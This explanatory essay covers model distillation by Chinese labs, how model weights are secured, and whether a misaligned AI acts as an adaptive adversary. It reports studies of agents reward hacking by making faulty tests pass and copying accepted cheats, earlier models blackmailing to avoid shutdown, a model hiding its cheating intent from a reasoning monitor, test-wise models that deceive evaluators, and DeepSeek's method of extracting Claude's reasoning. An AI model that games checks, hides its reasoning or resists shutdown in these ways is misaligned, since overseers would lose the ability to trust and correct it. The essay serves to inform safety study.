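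China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) quote the ministry's argument that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, and says that leading companies routinely distil their own models. It objects to the false accounts and to rivals taking abilities without permission.

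Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges, about nine times the February total, to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that at the end of September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much distillation matters to China's AI industry. A count of exchanges can't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without them.

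### Why a seller can't fully protect its answers

A much simpler product shows the difficulty. Suppose a company sells house valuations and keeps its formula secret. A customer asks about three houses.

| Area | Rooms | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m² | 3 | $280,000 |
| 101 m² | 3 | $282,000 |
| 100 m² | 4 | $290,000 |

The first two valuations show that a square metre adds $2,000, and the first and third show that a room adds $10,000. Subtracting $200,000 for the area and $30,000 for the rooms from the first valuation leaves $50,000. If the formula only adds these amounts, the customer has learned all of it from the paid valuations alone and can open a rival business.

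An AI model has vastly more numbers than this formula. A distiller trains his own model until it gives similar answers to similar questions, without recovering the original's numbers. Distillation works for the same reason, though. A correct solution to a programming problem is useful to the customer because it shows how to solve the problem, and a model in training can learn the same thing from it.

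The company could add random errors to its valuations. With errors of up to $5,000, three houses would no longer be enough, but the rival could ask about 300 and average out the errors. An honest customer who asks about one house would get a worse valuation. The American agencies recommend subtly altering answers only for suspected distillers. That spares most customers, but it depends on suspecting the right people, and the agencies say that distillers already check answer quality for signs of such countermeasures.

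A developer can also show only a model's answers and hide its reasoning, which gives anyone copying the model less to train on. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek got around this by asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer. Claude can't refuse all such requests, because many customers also want explanations.

Distillation is therefore a managed problem, and in one way it is easier to manage than the theft of weights. A distiller gains a little from each batch of answers, so a company that blocks 90% of the copying makes its rival's model worse or more expensive. The rival also has to start again when a better model comes out. As with spam, the company can aim to keep copying at a tolerable rate.

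### What hardware can close, and what it can't

The theft of weights over a network is much closer to the security problems that have been solved. Defenders have an exact rule to enforce, which is that the weights must never leave certain machines, and most people who work with a model don't need to read the whole file. RAND recommends developing devices for AI models similar to the hardware security modules that protect secret keys. Such a device would take in prompts and return answers, but would have no command for reading out the weights. An attacker who took over every other computer in the building could then use the model, but could copy it only by distillation.

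Confidential computing would help protect the weights by keeping them encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside a protected area of the processor, so even the machine's administrator can't read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step, though in 2024 it wasn't ready for this use. Level 5 also calls for formal proofs about key pieces of hardware. Such proofs are practical only if the trusted part is small, and they can miss flaws that their model of the system leaves out, as the seL4 proof missed Spectre.

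The main obstacle to using an isolated network is that it slows down research every day, whereas a parameterised query takes a programmer almost no extra work. A company that accepts the delay may fall behind one that doesn't, and after two years without a theft, its managers will probably start asking for exceptions.

Even the best hardware needs people to install it, repair it and approve its software. Suppose 1,000 employees can copy the weights, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year because of money, anger or blackmail. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. With 20 such employees, it is 0.2%. Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. Requiring two people to approve every copy also helps, since a spy then has to recruit both.

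But a spy can adapt to people in ways he can't adapt to a byte counter. If an engineer refuses his bribe, the spy can try threats, approach someone else, or get one of his own agents hired. No machine can check whether an employee is loyal, so RAND's higher security levels include integrity tests for staff, supervision of everyone who enters, and bodyguards for some executives. These measures have to continue for as long as the company has a model worth stealing. A country's own intelligence services can also come to a company with a court order or soldiers, and RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect where those services are willing to act against domestic companies.

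## Whether a misaligned AI system is an adaptive adversary

A misaligned AI system would get its aims from the company's own training, while a spy who wants the company's model weights has aims that the company did not give him. Alignment is the work of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. An aim here is an outcome that a system consistently acts to bring about, whether or not it feels anything.

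Alignment might be a safety problem, like building a bridge, or a security problem, like fighting spam. If it is a safety problem, engineers who learned to train systems with good aims could keep doing it, because a system with good aims has no reason to look for a way around its safeguards. But if training sometimes produced a capable system with the wrong aims, that system could study its restraints and change its method, and its developers' work to contain it would never end.

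### The security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that AI developers should think like security engineers. He set out the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded. A security expert in the dialogue explains that an attacker can find inputs that would almost never occur by chance. When her listener describes this as a battle of wits against an adversary, the expert calls that almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that searches hard enough for some result can reach states the designers never imagined, even if it isn't hostile.

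The dialogue also distinguishes the security mindset from what it calls ordinary paranoia. A paranoid programmer worries that somebody will read the file of passwords, so he encrypts the file and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can check a typed password against the hash but can't turn the hash back into the password, so the design doesn't rely on the file staying hidden. Yudkowsky argues that an AI design should likewise be safe however fast the system improves, rather than depend on a guess about the speed.

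In a 2016 essay, Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, went further and treated alignment and security problems as the same. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* gives his two reasons. An AI system that works in the real world has to cope with attackers anyway, and an attacker will probably produce any serious failure before it happens naturally. For example, if an oddly worded invoice can make an accounting system pay the wrong person, a fraudster will probably send one before an honest supplier does.

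Christiano's second reason has an exception. Fraudsters wouldn't be the first to find the failure if a system misbehaved only when it saw something outsiders can't fake, such as reliable evidence that its developers had stopped testing it.

### Goodhart's law

Developers can't measure a system's aims directly, so they score its behaviour and train it to get higher scores. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control, and this is now known as Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways it can happen. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a basketball team that picks players by height, and the example stretches to all four:

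- **Regressional:** The tallest applicant is probably good but seldom the best, because height is an imperfect guide to skill.
- **Extremal:** Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. A rule that works for ordinary heights can fail at extreme ones.
- **Causal:** If the coach gives everyone thick-soled shoes, their measured height rises but their skill doesn't.
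- **Adversarial:** Applicants who have heard about the rule put lifts in their own shoes.

A developer who searches through more programs can end up with a worse one, even if the model that wrote them isn't trying to cheat. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the programs a model might write fools the automatic grader into giving it top marks without doing the job, and that the developer keeps whichever program scores highest. The chance that at least one program fools the grader is 1% with ten programs to choose from, 63% with 1,000, and almost 100% with 10,000.

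Searching harder for high-scoring programs doesn't always backfire. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that equals the true goal plus an error. If the goal and the error both follow the same bell curve around zero, a program's expected quality is half its score, so a program that scores 6 is still expected to be better than one that scores 4, but by 1 point rather than 2. If very large errors are more common than very large successes, however, a higher score can go with a worse result among the top scorers. Whether strong optimisation ruins a measure therefore depends on how often the measure is badly wrong, and developers can try to make such errors rarer.

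*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured what happens when developers train a model too hard against an imperfect score. The paper left out adversarial failures because its models were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and it warned that its results might not hold for models that could.

### Cheating among AI agents

In AI research, reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on it with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so no correct program could pass that test. The agents were told not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't do the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

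When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When he gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team agents who didn't get it.

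Cheating spread quickly when agents saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Of those agents, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats didn't stop them spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid also put a single cheating agent into networks of 256 agents and labelled nothing as accepted. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

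Agents that learned what would pass the check cheated far more often. This cheating is therefore a security problem by the test of whether the failure rate changes when someone learns how the defence works.

But the agents didn't behave much like burglars, who wouldn't stop because a sign said burglary was forbidden. When an honest agent posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, cheating fell from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. Warnings did much less once the system had accepted a cheat, when 82% still cheated. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the earlier acceptance as a reason to copy the cheat. Vaid thinks they treated the label as permission, and that the record also gave them a method they might not have found themselves. The agents had a goal, saw the check and changed their method, but they seem to have been copying what the system tolerated more than trying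 to defeat the check.

The models also differed. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, a result compatible with a cheating rate of up to about 3.5%. Every model had the same task and check, so the difference must come from the models themselves, and Vaid suggests that training may partly explain it. He also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. All his tasks were programming problems, he planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about 80% of his agents ran on a single OpenAI model.

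### An opponent that its developer shapes

An AI developer has more control over its model than a bank has over card thieves. The developer chooses what the model learns from, can put it in the same situation a thousand times, and can change its weights if the results are unsatisfactory. The argument that security problems are permanent assumes that attackers keep a motive. Successful alignment would remove that motive, whereas defences such as parameterised queries and hardware keys only block a route of attack.

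Yudkowsky wants developers to avoid a contest with their AI systems. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states his rule that developers should design an advanced AI system so that it never comes into conflict with its operators. If the system has an off-switch, engineers should first ask how to build a system that wants the switch to exist, and only then how to guard the switch. They can still add safeguards, just as a nuclear power plant has a containment shell even though its core isn't meant to melt. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky says that security against an opponent far more intelligent than people is probably unobtainable, so "the winning move is not to play." He recommends the security mindset mainly to avoid building such an opponent by mistake.

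This is harder than it sounds. Suppose a robot gets one point for fetching coffee, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.9 points, and if it disables the switch, it expects one. A designer could give it s points for being off after someone presses the switch. Leaving the switch alone is then worth

0.9 + 0.1s

If s is less than one, the robot still does better by disabling the switch, and if s is more than one, it does better by getting someone to press it. It gains nothing from interfering only when s is exactly one, and even then it has no reason to repair a broken switch. Yudkowsky describes similar fixes that fail. For example, a robot that wants the switch pressed whenever its operators want it pressed has a reason to change what they want. He says that how to put his principle into practice is "a major open problem".

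Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that lessons from security transfer badly to machine learning. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks may soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But if a training method gives models good aims 99% of the time, the training process won't change to make the method fail, because it isn't an adversary. Pope also thinks neural networks are too strange for analogies with other kinds of engineering. For example, researchers can sometimes rearrange parts of a network without much harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually turns its output into nonsense.

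Pope accepts that users attack models and that a misaligned system would be an adversary. He and Yudkowsky both want developers to avoid creating one, but Pope thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does.

Pope is right that the training process has no goal of its own and learns nothing about its developers, but the trained system may be able to have goals and learn about its developers. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares such a system to a badly built bridge that looks for its own weak points and hides them from the engineers. A 99% success rate may also be too low. If companies trained 100 powerful models and each had an independent 1% chance of bad aims, there would be a 63% chance that at least one had them. That probability doesn't depend on an adversary adapting, but one such model might be enough to cause a disaster.

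### Whether alignment can be finished

Alignment could remain unfinished even if no AI system ever worked against its developers. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose a model does a million tasks a year and fails seriously in one out of 10,000, or 100 times a year. If its successor fails half as often but people rely on it for three times as many tasks, it will fail 150 times a year, and its developers will have more left to do than before.

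Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, he describes automated audits in which one AI system tries to draw a model into bad behaviour and another judges the result. On these audits, Anthropic's models improved a good deal during 2025. Some earlier models would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added training material aimed at this kind of behaviour, and the behaviour fell to almost nothing from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. Leike now thinks the problem looks solvable, but says it has not yet been solved.

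Developers can still read what their models write and judge whether it is good, but Leike thinks they won't be able to do this reliably once models far exceed them. He thinks people only need to build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research, and that they can trust to do the rest, rather than align a far more capable model directly. A reader of his essay objected that many copies of one model would make the same mistakes, so they couldn't check each other's work as independent scientists do. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure.

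Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agrees with Leike about current models, calling most of them pretty well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025). He worries most about a kind of training that hasn't happened much yet, in which models learn to pursue long-term goals in the world, as the head of a company does. Such training rewards gathering money and influence, because these help with almost any goal. A model with a long-term goal of its own would also have a reason to behave well during training so that its developers wouldn't change the goal, and training that rewards only results would then have nothing to correct.

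In September 2026 Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that he added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* notes that he considers the risk from existing models low. Christiano has become more worried too. In September, Semafor quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) reports his view that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. Several approaches together might do better.

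These people disagree about the odds, but none of them says the work is finished or impossible to finish. Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, thinks the outcome depends heavily on effort. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he believes international coordination and serious investment could reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment to 7%.

### Two models that pass the same tests

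If a company's model behaves well in all 10,000 tests, it might be a sincere model, which behaves well because it has the aims its developers intended. Or it might be a test-wise model, which has other aims and has learned to recognise what its developers examine.

If the company has the sincere model, nobody has to outwit it. Even if the model became ten times as capable and noticed a hole in the company's monitoring, it would have no use for the hole and would probably report it, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test. The company would still need engineers and security staff, because the model could make mistakes and criminals could still try to jailbreak it.

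A model that can tell tests from real work meets every part of the definition of an adaptive adversary. It has a goal, can observe the tests, can change its behaviour, and gets a new chance with every task. Each new test gives it more evidence for telling the two apart, and a more capable model is better at doing so.

Good test results may do little to separate the two. Say the company starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that it has the test-wise model. If that model passes all the tests with probability p, and the sincere one always passes, then after a perfect result the chance is

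0.1p/(0.1p + 0.9)

| How often the test-wise model slips | Chance that it passes all 10,000 tests | Chance, after a perfect result, that the company has it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tests | 0.005% | 0.0005% |
| Once in 10,000 tests | 37% | 3.9% |
| Once in a million tests | 99% | 9.9% |

Passing the tests is excellent evidence that a model is not a clumsy deceiver, but almost no evidence that it is not a careful one. According to Hubinger, the misaligned models that researchers have caught so far were clumsy and often wrote down their bad reasons where anyone could read them.

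Training on the test results weakens the evidence. Each time the company trains away a slip, the training may improve the model's aims or only teach the model to hide them better, and either way the next round of tests looks cleaner. Barak accepts that models may recognise tests and that monitoring misses things, but he thinks this leaves a limited gap between how aligned a model looks and how aligned it is. That seems right for today's models, which developers can also monitor in use. The gap could widen as models get better at recognising tests, and the test results wouldn't show it.

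The company could therefore have solved the problem without knowing it. The owner of a lock that nobody has picked is in a similar position, but an AI system, unlike a lock, may be trying to look safe.

More promising evidence may come from inside the model. Hubinger argues that a more capable model may be better at pretending to be aligned, but not clearly better at doing so without thinking about the pretense. Researchers can already read a little of a model's internal activity. In a small open model, Vaid measured this activity on a scale from 0 (an agent working alone) to 1 (an agent told that cheating was permitted). Agents that saw a cheat labeled as accepted averaged 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without the label averaged 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so the measure is rough. Researchers can test better measures by training a model to have a hidden bad aim and checking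 whether their methods find it.

Goodhart's law also applies to these measurements. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment in which researchers used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and catch reward hacking. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the training score and trained the model heavily on that score, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention.

A developer can avoid this by using such a measurement to find the cause of a problem, without training the model to score well on it. Leike reports that Anthropic did something like this with Claude Opus 4.5. His colleagues found and removed training material that was making the model more likely to notice when it was being tested. The finished model noticed tests less often and also behaved better in them. If it had been behaving well only because it knew it was being watched, it would be expected to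 behave worse.
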